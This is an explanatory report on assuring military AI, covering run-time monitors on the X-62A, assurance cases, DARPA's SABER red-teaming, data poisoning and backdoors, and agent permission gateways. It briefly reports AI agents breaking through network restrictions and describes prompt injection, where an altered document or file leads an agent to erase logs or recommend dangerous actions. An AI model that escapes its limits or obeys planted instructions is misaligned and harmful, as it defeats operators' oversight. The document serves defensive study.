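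The process is only a proposal, and it sets no required level of performance and assigns no roles. Developers write the criteria for accepting their own system, so a careless developer could choose a threat model that leaves out adversaries. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's existing route for buying software and found that controls for AI often exist in principle but are missing from the guidance that programmes follow, so officials must already know what to ask suppliers for.

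The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) organises the work by stage of development. Its ten levels run from a first idea to monitoring in service, and each ends with a review and a period of testing. At the second level, researchers and technical military reviewers judge the first small experiments. This catches problems early, but the commander could not tell from the records of ten reviews alone which claims the tarpaulin affects. The paper also lists trustworthiness properties and ways to measure them, including simulated attacks. EU defence ministries approved it in December 2024, according to Delft University of Technology's entry for the paper. It is guidance, so armed forces can ignore it, and the agency does not seem to have revised it since.

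### Cases written to reach the wanted answer

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so the work became a paper exercise to document this belief.

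Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Powell and Oswald (2024), writing about British national security, say assurance can become "a rubber-stamping exercise" if the buyer does not examine a case closely enough.

The main remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge the case. The base could ask an outside team to write a counter-case arguing that an enemy can get a truck to the gate unseen. That team would have a reason to look for published attacks, which the system's own engineers might prefer not to find. But reviewers need to understand both safety engineering and data science, and few people do. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) adds that it is hard to find objective criteria that would lead different auditors to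 the same verdict. Suppliers may also want to protect trade secrets by hiding parts of a case, which outsiders then couldn't challenge.

### Putting a number on confidence

The base's engineers have 95% confidence in the results of each of two sets of drives. It would be a mistake for an official to multiply the two figures and report 90% confidence in the top claim, because the second 95% applies only to the red team's best design and leaves out the chance that an enemy has a better one. The calculation still gives 90% after the university group publishes its pattern, even though the top claim has lost its support.

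Researchers have proposed more sophisticated calculations, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed in 2017 that these can also give implausible results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic" and says engineers will often have to settle for a verbal judgement such as "adequate". The sensible compromise is to use numbers where tests support them, as with the 300 drives, and to describe the remaining doubts in words. The commander then has no single score but can see what could go wrong.

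### Claims that go out of date

The accuracy claim weakens when the traffic, the cameras or the model changes, and the base can monitor all three. Work in a distant laboratory, or secret work by an enemy, can invalidate the resistance claim, and the base may not know it has happened. If both claims expire after the same period, the base will either recheck accuracy more often than it needs to or rely on the resistance claim for too long.

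Engineers can give each claim in an assurance case its own expiry date and review the claim when it expires. If they look for new attacks only at these reviews, an attack that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for an average of six months with yearly reviews and six weeks with quarterly ones. Expiry dates work better when certain events, such as the publication of an attack, also trigger an early review. Neither measure reveals an attack that the enemy keeps secret.

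Agents make this harder because they can change without a software update. An agent that remembers earlier sessions changes slightly from one week to the next, so its test results may go out of date. Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which evidence expires and naming an owner for the uncertainty that remains. Without an owner, people can keep relying on a claim after it has expired.

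Software can do some of the record-keeping. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), which covers defence systems whose capabilities come mainly from software, cites the Evidential Tool Bus, a framework that produces a new time-stamped assurance record after each patch. Officials can use these records to see what changed in their own system and why, but the records don't cover improvements in the enemy's methods.

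### Whether cases improve decisions

There is little evidence that assurance cases lead to better decisions, and much of it comes from the experience of people who write or review them. After the Nimrod disaster, Haddon-Cave wanted the RAF to keep using safety cases, but to make them shorter, easier to understand and written closer to the people who operate the aircraft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is more cautious, warning that safety cases may be inadvisable for the most advanced models unless developers and regulators solve problems such as the lack of an established method.

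Researchers could help settle the question with an experiment that gives some officers the base's full assurance case and others only its test scores. They would then tell both groups about the tarpaulin and see which officers post sentries and which continue to trust a quiet screen. There seems to be no published study of this kind for military AI.

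## Designing a system so that a deceived AI does not fail the mission

The base's top claim failed because it depended on how one vision model would react to a pattern it had never seen. Engineers can make the base depend less on the model, for example by burying a wire loop in each road 500 metres from the gate, like the loops that operate some traffic lights. The loop senses the metal in a van whatever the van looks like, and cutting the wire sets off a fault alarm. The tarpaulin then no longer hides an attacker, and the guards need the cameras only to identify the kind of vehicle approaching.

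### Placing as little trust in the model as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby make the general argument for such designs. Engineers can build a part without faults, catch its errors before they do harm, or recover afterwards. Classical assurance relies mainly on building parts without faults, but nobody understands a trained model well enough to do that. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore concentrate on catching the model's errors. They would let the model do the complicated work, surround it with simpler parts that engineers can assure in the usual way, and base the assurance case on those parts. Engineers have long used similar methods when a critical system includes commercial software of unknown quality.

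Suppose a model proposes a dangerous manoeuvre on one flight in 1,000, and a simple guard fails to stop one in 10,000 of these. A dangerous manoeuvre then gets through on one flight in ten million. If an enemy makes the model propose one on every flight, the rate rises a thousandfold, to one flight in 10,000. Without the guard, every flight would be in danger. The calculation assumes that the enemy cannot also interfere with the guard.

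The alternative is to make the model itself more reliable through better training and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this work but don't think it amounts to assurance. Many defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which supports their view. A better model is still useful because the guard has to intervene less often. Reese and colleagues also recommend layers of defence against backdoors.

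### How a run-time monitor takes over

A guard that watches a system in use and takes over or stops it at a limit is called a run-time monitor. On an aircraft that must stay inside a fenced-off block of airspace, it can work like this:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command, such as a steep bank to the right.
2. The monitor calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a fixed backup manoeuvre now, such as a level turn away from the fence.
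3. If the manoeuvre would leave plenty of room, the monitor passes on the proposed command. If the room has almost run out, a switch gives control to the backup.
4. Once the aircraft is safe, the switch can return control to the complex controller.

The monitor has to act early because an aircraft can't turn on the spot. The radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ)

Here V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.35 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the fence must therefore start turning about 12 seconds before it would cross, and slightly earlier to allow time to roll into the bank. A monitor that checked only whether the aircraft was still inside the fence would react too late. A bank of 75 degrees cuts the radius to about 1.1 kilometres, but the pilot then feels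 nearly four times normal gravity.

### The X-62A and its safety limits

The best-known aircraft of this kind is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that experimental software can fly it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes its protections while planning a hypothetical test. The aircraft confines experiments to part of the range of speeds and manoeuvres that an F-16 can safely handle, which leaves room to recover. If the software crosses a limit, a "safety trip" turns it off and restores the ordinary F-16 controls. A safety pilot on board can also take over at any time.

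AI agents flew the aircraft on 12 test flights in December 2022. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the safety trips let the team update an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the project went from installing its first agents to flying dogfights against crewed F-16s in less than a year. Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft travels 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

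This pace is relevant to the dispute over fast updates. If the safety argument depends on a fixed monitor, retraining the agent does not make the evidence for the monitor outdated. Testers still have to find out whether the new agent fights well, but they can do so in flight without first proving that all its commands will be safe.

In September 2024, the school tested a gentler kind of monitor called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain that it blends two commands instead of switching abruptly between them:

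command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The quantity h measures how much room the backup manoeuvre would leave, and β sets how sharply the monitor reacts as that room shrinks. If the designers measure room in seconds and set β to 0.5, the backup supplies less than 1% of the command with ten seconds of room, 37% with two seconds, and all of it with none.

A human pilot deliberately tried to fly the aircraft past its limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. In another, the pilot kept trying to roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds, while Guardrails held the jet parallel to it. The aircraft stayed inside its altitude limits and its fence, though it bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the floor. It briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because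 the monitor's model simplifies how the real controls respond. A slightly lower limit in the software would solve this.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points, spread over five flights, as successes. Even if the 14 were independent random trials, a system that failed 19% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing them all. The mathematics behind Guardrails adds to the evidence, but it describes a simplified aircraft in still air. Singletary also heads a company that develops safety technology of this kind. The hostile pilot was a useful stand-in for a deceived AI because the monitor responds to a dangerous command the same way whoever sends it. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) offers evidence on a related monitor with a neural network at the controls, but only from simulation.

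The X-62A has since begun to find its own targets. In April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, and engineers separately tested new rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The aircraft is now getting a new radar and more computing power. A job advertisement from the contractor MTSI, *Research Flight Test Engineer*, says the work began in May 2026 and should last until about March 2027.

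The Air Force has received more than 30 proposals for flights in fiscal 2027 and 2028 but had planned to choose only three research scenarios, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). Pilots will remain on board for safety. The method is also spreading to fighters from the regular fleet. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 under human supervision.

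### What a monitor cannot check

Safety trips don't detect when an AI is pursuing the wrong target. In the infrared intercepts, the agent could have followed the wrong aircraft and completed the intercept without breaking any limit on height, speed or position. Similarly, a drone whose recogniser mistakes a bus for a launcher can fly to the bus while staying within all its flight limits.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by separating perception from action. Perception builds a picture of the surroundings, and the action software decides what to do about it. A simple guard can check an action against the picture, but this doesn't help if the picture is wrong. To check the picture, the guard needs another source of information. It can use an altimeter for a height limit or a navigation system for a geofence, as long as the enemy hasn't fed the aircraft a false position. But no instrument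 that simple can tell a bus from a launcher.

A monitor can still block some mistaken strikes by comparing the target's coordinates with a list of schools and hospitals. But someone has to keep the list up to date. A list based on the outdated maps behind the Minab strike would not have protected the school.

Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle its own closed track, so that it no longer has to recognise other traffic. The loop in the base's roads does something similar, because it only has to detect a large piece of metal, not recognise a vehicle by its appearance. Armies can do this around their own bases, depots and airfields, but not on a battlefield, which they can't close off.

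### Why two detectors may fail together

Where no simple guard exists, designers can add a second detector. Suppose an enemy's paint schemes fool each of two detectors 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the schemes fool both detectors 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If a scheme that fools one detector also fools the other in 60% of cases, the schemes fool both 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.6), which is 12 times as often and not much better than the 5% for a single detector.

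A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. For example, two recognisers may both fail because they share training photos, a poisoned file or a camera. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently. They also see no strong reason to expect independence, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

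Testers can measure how often the two detectors fail together by showing the second detector the paint schemes that fooled the first. If none of 60 such schemes fools the second, then by the rule of three, at most 5% of schemes that fool the first would also fool the second, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to schemes like those tested. An enemy who knows about both detectors can search for a scheme that fools both, as Carlini and Wagner did with a classifier and the network meant to detect attacks on it.

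Using different sensors usually helps more than using different models. Two models given the same photograph depend on the same pixels, so one coat of paint may fool both. A thermal camera detects the engine's heat, which ordinary paint does little to hide, so the enemy also has to hide the heat without spoiling the visual disguise. A barn roof, or a net that hides heat as well as shape, can still defeat both sensors.

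The rule for combining detectors also affects how easily an enemy can deceive the system. If the system reports a launcher when either of two detectors identifies one, an enemy has to fool both to hide a launcher but only one to create a false target. If each detector independently mistakes a decoy for a launcher 5% of the time, at least one does so 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²). Requiring both to agree makes false targets harder to create but real launchers easier to hide. A military could therefore let either detector prompt a search but require both to agree before a strike.

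More sensors can also confuse a system. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The sensors then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and the software never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a particularly poor way to combine sensors, but add that nobody knows how to assure the better methods now in use.

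### Fallbacks that an enemy can trigger

When detectors disagree or a monitor steps in, the system needs a fallback behaviour that its designers chose in advance. A drone might circle, fly home or land. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as graceful degradation, in which a system loses some of its abilities instead of failing outright.

An enemy can exploit a system's safety rules. Suppose a convoy of driverless trucks stops whenever its cameras and radar disagree about an obstacle. An enemy could hang a sheet with a picture of a boulder across the road and stop the convoy within artillery range, without the trucks breaking any safety rule. Sofia and colleagues argue that methods proven in civilian industry still need testing under adversarial conditions. The convoy illustrates why, since few people want to trap civilian trucks.

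A system in battle may have no safe way to stop, unlike a nuclear reactor, which can shut down and be fairly safe. For example, the 2003 order that barred Patriot units from firing was a risky fallback.

Several levels of fallback make this kind of attack less useful. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a nuclear plant has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that brings the plant back within safe bounds without shutting it down, and a shutdown system for emergencies. The convoy could likewise slow down, then try to steer round the obstacle, then ask a remote operator, and stop only if none of this worked.

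Designers must also decide how long a fallback should last. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that can return control quickly from "latched" ones, which keep control until the system meets set conditions. Latching prevents rapid switching, but it may let an enemy who triggers the fallback once disable the system for longer. Before choosing a fallback, designers should work out what an enemy would gain by triggering it every day.

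### Narrow permissions for software agents

Designers can restrict what an AI agent on a computer network may do. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) recommend "bounded deployment" for AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure. The operator limits the agent's authority, its connections and the damage it can cause, keeps a way to undo its actions, and requires a person to approve some of them.

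Suppose an Army AI agent investigates suspicious files. It has no direct access to the network and sends each request to a gateway, a small conventional program with a list of permitted actions. The agent may read logs and disconnect one workstation at a time, but it may not delete anything. If an intruder's file tricks the agent into trying to erase the logs, the gateway blocks the request because deletion isn't on its list, whereas a filter would have to recognise the attack.

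It also can't detect when a permitted action is unwise. The intruder could trick the agent into disconnecting a headquarters' workstations one by one. A limit of three disconnections an hour would give staff time to notice but would slow the response to a real intrusion. Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can read war plans and send email can leak the plans, so designers can give these abilities to separate agents and control what passes between them.

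The gateway must also be secure, because agents can break through network restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A small gateway gives engineers less code to check, but the operating system and network beneath it may still have flaws.

### Giving people enough time to refuse

Human approval adds protection only if the person has the time and information to disagree. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity operator whose AI assistant has read a document that an attacker altered. The assistant recommends a dangerous switching action, and the operator, short of time and flooded with alerts, accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure. Automation bias makes this more likely. Approval also adds little if the person sees only the image that fooled the recogniser, because it may fool the person too. A view from a different sensor would give the person a better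 chance of catching the error.

A high tempo leaves people little time to check each target. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking the 1,000 targeting decisions an hour that intelligence officials want would take 84 people working without a break. Designers can protect the checks by making the software hold every target until someone has approved it. A shortage of people then creates a queue instead of shortening each check, and commanders can see how many more people they would need to go faster.

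Holding the decision works for a strike on a building, which will still be there in an hour, but not against an incoming missile or in a dogfight, when there may be only a second to act. In those cases, people have to decide beforehand where, when and against what the system may act. A simple monitor can enforce the limits on place and time, but nobody will check the identity of each target. Commanders should therefore give such a system the most freedom where a mistaken identification would endanger the fewest people, such as over open sea that civilian ships and aircraft have left.

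## Red-teaming, monitoring and renewed approval

A test before fielding covers one version of a system and the attacks its testers knew about, but the system and the attacks can both change within weeks. Sofia and colleagues point out that armies buy platforms over decades but may update the AI models inside them within hours. An official who approves a platform once for its whole service life is therefore also approving models that have not been trained yet.

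Approval therefore works better as a cycle:

1. A red team attacks the system.
2. The approving official records the conditions under which the results hold.
3. Operators and software watch the system in use.
4. When a condition changes, testers re-examine the system, and the official renews, narrows or withdraws the approval.

The Pentagon has little experience of attacking its own battlefield AI. Bastian (2025) wrote in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that such red-teaming "does not exist" under operational conditions, and that the Pentagon had no testing ground for it and no proper guidelines for certifying red teams. Bastian manages SABER, the DARPA programme meant to change this.

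### How SABER attacks a vehicle

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team can assess battlefield AI more effectively if it combines the latest physical, AI, cyber and electronic warfare methods. A physical attack might use a printed patch, and an electronic one might disturb a sensor. A team could also use the methods in sequence, for example by breaking into a database of training images, using the images to build a model similar to the target, designing a patch that fools this model, and putting the patch beside a track. DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain.

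Bastian identifies eight places where an enemy could attack, from the environment that supplies the training data to the feed into the finished model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes an attack that a single test could miss. An intruder could poison the training data so that the model does badly in one particular environment "while still performing well on test ranges".

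The programme has two nine-month exercises, the first on self-driving ground vehicles and the second on rotary-wing drones. Each exercise has four experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. The red team gets no passwords, model weights or planted backdoors in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that each experiment will last at least a week and that DARPA will vary how much the team can see, from everything to almost nothing. This variation could be the most useful part of the programme, because most laboratory studies give the attacker full access. DARPA therefore treats their results as an upper bound, and nobody knows how much less a real enemy would achieve.

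SABER covers no language models and does not develop defences, though the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' developers. The team is allowed to change a vehicle's steering by tampering with the AI, but not by taking over the steering directly. A vehicle could therefore do well in SABER and still be easy to hack.

### Measuring the effect on the mission

A patch that fools a camera's recogniser in nine images out of ten may not slow a vehicle at all if its laser scanner still sees the track. SABER therefore measures the ground vehicle's average speed towards its goal, and the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that the drones complete. It combines this with the effort the attack takes:

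effectiveness = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. DARPA wants effectiveness to rise 10% above the baseline by month three, 20% by month six and 40% by month nine.

The red team could meet the last target without doing any more damage. With equal weights, an attack that cuts the vehicle to 60% of its normal speed (P = 0.6), with T at 0.5 and C at 0.4, scores 2. Cutting T to 0.25 and C to 0.22 raises the score to 2.8, but the vehicle still travels at 60% of its normal speed. A cheap, quick attack is a greater threat because an enemy can repeat it, so the formula makes sense as a measure of the red team, but a commander needs to know P separately. An average speed can also understate severe damage. If an attack sends one vehicle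 in 20 over a cliff and the other 19 arrive on time, the average falls by only 5%.

No results from SABER appear to be public as of early December 2026. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the known contracts came later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported one for $3.9 million in February, and HigherGov's contract record *HR001126CE029* shows one for Lockheed Martin worth up to $4.7 million in the same month. Kitware (2026) announced a third, for $4 million, in May. If the 24 months began in February, the ground exercise should run until February 2027 and the drone exercise until November 2027. Participants need Secret clearances, and DARPA reviews anything they want to publish, so outsiders may not learn much even after the exercises end.

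The ground vehicle is probably RACER, since a bidder's question assumed so and DARPA did not correct the assumption. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) dates the announcement that RACER was ready for military units to January 14, 2026, before any of the known SABER contracts. DARPA therefore seems to have declared the vehicle ready before hiring the people who would red-team it.

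### What it means when a red team fails

When a red team fails to break a system, it shows only that this team did not find a way in with the access and time it had. The more likely the team was to find a weakness if one existed, the more reassuring the result is.

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50% chance that a recogniser has a weakness an enemy could use, and that a red team would have a 10% chance of finding it each week if it exists. In three weeks, the team would have a 27% chance of finding such a weakness (1 − 0.9³). If it finds nothing, the officer's estimate should fall from 50% to about 42%. After six months without success, it should fall to about 6%. An equally skilled enemy with a year to search would have a more than 99% chance of finding the weakness if it exists.

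In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the most that one test result can change a belief about a system's safety under a fixed testing budget. This limit depends less on an attack's success rate than on how well the test separates safe systems from unsafe ones. If a red team breaks every system it tests, its results don't help a buyer choose between them. Kaur checked eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

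The 10% in the example is invented, but a military could estimate the real figure by planting flaws in copies of the system and counting how many the team finds. A team that finds 14 of 20 would probably find about 70% of similar flaws. The result is weak evidence about kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

Results also depend on who is in the team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and lists the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds among the things that change the outcome. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 69 papers on conventional cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber teams in the review exploited an AI component and none of the AI teams reported exploiting ordinary software, although an enemy would use whichever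 was easier. Some experts want to keep the two fields separate because AI flaws are different in kind, but Sinha and colleagues would merge them, and SABER takes a similar approach by using a mixed team.

### What should reopen an approval

The approving official should write down conditions that someone can check. "Approved for intelligence use" rules out almost nothing. "Approved for daylight images from these two drones, over this region, with this version of the model" makes it obvious when a unit has gone beyond the evidence. The record should also give the red team's access, time and skills, and any weakness it found that nobody has fixed. Five events should then trigger a new look:

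- **A relevant new attack.** Testers try it on the current system. If it works, the official restricts the use it affects. Someone needs the job of reading research and intelligence reports for such attacks.
- **A model update.** Testers repeat everything that depends on the model's behaviour. Evidence about a separate monitor or gateway still stands if neither has changed.
- **A new sensor or data source.** The Air Force's targeting program failed when a second sensor looked from a different angle. For a language model, adding social media posts to its sources lets anyone with an account write to it.
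- **A new theatre.** The roads, vehicles and weather differ, and so does the enemy. A threat model written for a militia that can buy paint doesn't cover a state that can break into a supplier.
- **An incident.** This should include near misses, such as a false target that an analyst caught in time.

Most triggers for renewed approval require repeating only part of the original evaluation. Adding a new camera, for example, does not require rechecking who can log in to the server.

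### When new models arrive faster than test results

Language models are the hardest case because they change so often. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil alongside Google's Gemini. Each of the three has its own release schedule.

A supplier might release a new model every 45 days when a full evaluation takes 90. Under the 30-day deployment rule, the Pentagon would start using each model 30 days after its release and replace it on day 75. The test results would arrive on day 90, 15 days after the model left service.

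Each supplier would need two test teams working continuously to keep up (90 / 45), so three suppliers would need six. At ten people per team, that is 60 skilled testers for one mission. More teams would not produce any result sooner unless they could split up a single evaluation. Testers are not plentiful either, and the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, already warns that shortfalls in test resources compromise the department's capacity to test and field weapons.

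Automation could shorten the wait. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a tool that ran a limited assessment in about three hours, and its developers say that even comprehensive assessments take days instead of weeks. They also accept that no fixed catalogue of attacks, including their own list of over 45, can be complete. The Army's related project, Gatekeeper, went live in October 2026 to speed up security approvals for suppliers' software. It will soon use frontier AI models in its tests, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). But faster security approval does not replace testing whether a planted sentence can mislead the model.

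A quick automated test is most useful for comparing a new version with the old one, provided both face the same test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of safety. If an attack works 5% of the time, testers who allow one attempt will report a 5% success rate, while testers who allow ten and count any success will report about 40% for the same model. Repeating a fixed set of attacks makes versions comparable, but *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a red team should also look for new failures.

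The Pentagon could also let critical missions skip releases. If a targeting cell took only every third model, and only after its 90-day evaluation, it would change models every 135 days and always use a model whose evaluation was finished. One evaluation team per supplier would be enough. However, the cell's models would be between 90 and 225 days old and might lack new abilities and recent security fixes. Staff who edit memos could still get each new model within 30 days.

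### Watching for attacks in use

Monitoring can show that something has changed since the tests. The simplest method is to count detections. If a recogniser usually reports about 40 vehicles a day on a road, chance will often move the count up or down by six or so. A drop to 15 deserves investigation. But if an enemy hides only four launchers, the count falls to about 36, which is within the normal variation.

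Every morning, software can also send the model a few images with known answers. Wrong answers would suggest a faulty installation or a swapped model, though a model with a backdoor would pass this check.

To find what the model has missed, people have to look at images in which it reported nothing. Suppose 20 of 10,000 such images show a disguised launcher. An analyst who checks 200 at random has a 33% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. Reaching 95% would mean checking about 1,500 images, which takes over four hours at ten seconds each. Even then, the analyst would have to recognise the launcher under its disguise.

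Some attacks go unnoticed at first, and a unit may learn that its model missed a hidden launcher only when the launcher fires. If the unit has kept the original images, testers can examine them to see what fooled the model. Units need similar records for language models. If an agent's log lists every document it read before each action, staff who find a planted instruction in one document can trace every summary and decision that drew on that document.

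An incident report needs to include the model version, the input, the output and what the operator did, so that testers can reproduce the failure. Suppliers should report too, since an attack may hit their civilian customers first. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reports don't help if nobody acts on them, however. Tests had shown Patriot's misclassification problem before 2003, but engineers had not fully fixed it.

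### Going back to an earlier model

If an update causes problems, a unit can return to the previous model, which is called rollback. The unit has to keep the old model together with its settings and supporting software, and practise the switch in advance. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the contract should stop the supplier from retiring the old version too soon. The old model's approval is valid only if the conditions of that approval still hold.

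Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help if that version has the same weakness. If someone poisoned a dataset two years ago, every model trained on it since may contain the same backdoor. To find a clean version, engineers need to know where each model came from.

Engineers can search signed records for every model that used the poisoned data. The base in the earlier example checked only the fingerprint of its finished model file, but datasets can have signed fingerprints too. The team that trains a model signs a record linking the fingerprints of the training datasets to that of the finished model. The testers and the unit that installs the model add their own signatures.

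A team that unknowingly signs poisoned data still produces a valid record. Commercial suppliers may also refuse to say what data they used, in which case the record begins with the finished model.

### Repairs that create new weaknesses

Developers often retrain a model after a red team finds vulnerabilities. *ARES* (2026) reports that after one such repair of a language model, the rate at which the red team discovered vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3% in a second round. The remaining failures were of a different kind and often involved complex or ambiguous requests. Trying to remove those as well typically makes a model refuse far too many harmless requests.

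Excessive refusal can be a security weakness for a military user. If a model refuses to discuss explosives, an enemy could stop it from summarising a document by adding a paragraph about bomb-making. After a repair, testers should therefore check that the model still does its normal work, as well as repeat the old attacks. A different team should look for new weaknesses, because the original team may search mostly where it did before.

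New defensive tools can cause the same problem. Through Project Griffin, the Army aims to build AI agents that act automatically against intruders on its networks. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), an Army official warned that vulnerable agents would make things worse, because "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

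### Sharing weaknesses without helping the enemy

A unit that discovers a paint scheme that defeats its recogniser should warn every other unit that uses the same model. But the finding is probably classified, and the other units, allied forces or the supplier's engineers may not have the clearance to read it. They may then have to discover the problem themselves, possibly in combat.

Under the software industry's coordinated disclosure procedure, whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes it once a fix is ready. Many AI flaws have no known fix, so Sinha and colleagues expect publication to take longer and to require coordination among more organisations. They would also record the general weakness separately from each attack that uses it. For example, developers might close the entry for one patterned tarpaulin by retraining the model, while the entry for printed patterns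 in general stayed open.

One compromise is to report each finding in two parts. All users would get a short warning about what not to rely on, such as "do not treat a road as clear based on the recogniser alone". Only the people who test and repair the model would get the pattern itself. If the warning leaked, an enemy would still learn something from it, but much less than from the pattern.

The Pentagon already has a channel that could carry such warnings. DC3, its cyber crime centre, has developed a platform that automatically shares information about malware and other cyber threats with defence contractors. A malware file's fingerprint identifies it on any computer, but a paint scheme may fool one model and not another, so its entry would also have to specify which models and sensors it has been tried against, and in what conditions.

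## Who checks military AI, and with what authority

A warning about a weak model protects nobody unless someone can then restrict how units use it. Suppose a supplier offers a targeting cell a new version of its recogniser. Five parties have a say in whether the cell uses it:

- The supplier trained the model and ran the first tests, so it has the most evidence. It also has a contract to keep.
- The programme office, which buys the system, writes the requirements and can reject the new version. Its managers have to answer for delays, which gives them a reason to accept it.
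- Independent testers work for someone other than the programme's manager. They can usually report a problem but not block the system.
- The commander can refuse to use the recogniser, but knows only what the others pass on.
- Congress can require a test by law or cut off the money, but it seldom looks at a single model.

### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon's best-known independent tester is its operational test office, DOT&E. Congress created it in 1983 after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, and required it to report directly to both the defence secretary and Congress, as an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) recounts. For major weapons, the director approves the plan for operational tests and reports on the results before full production begins. The director has no veto, but a bad report makes it harder for officials to go ahead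 quietly.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examines the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 after it and 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which draws on the audit.

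GAO's figures for each unit add up to 89 posts before the cut, not 126, so the office at first lost either two-thirds or three-quarters of its posts, depending on which total is used. The recovery was uneven. By January 2026 the cyber unit had nine posts, down from ten before the cut, and the land warfare unit had five, down from 19. The office can probably examine network-defence agents better than driverless vehicles as a result. The Pentagon also closed a directorate that dealt with emerging technologies.

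The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so not all of the 92 lost a check they needed. The office removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

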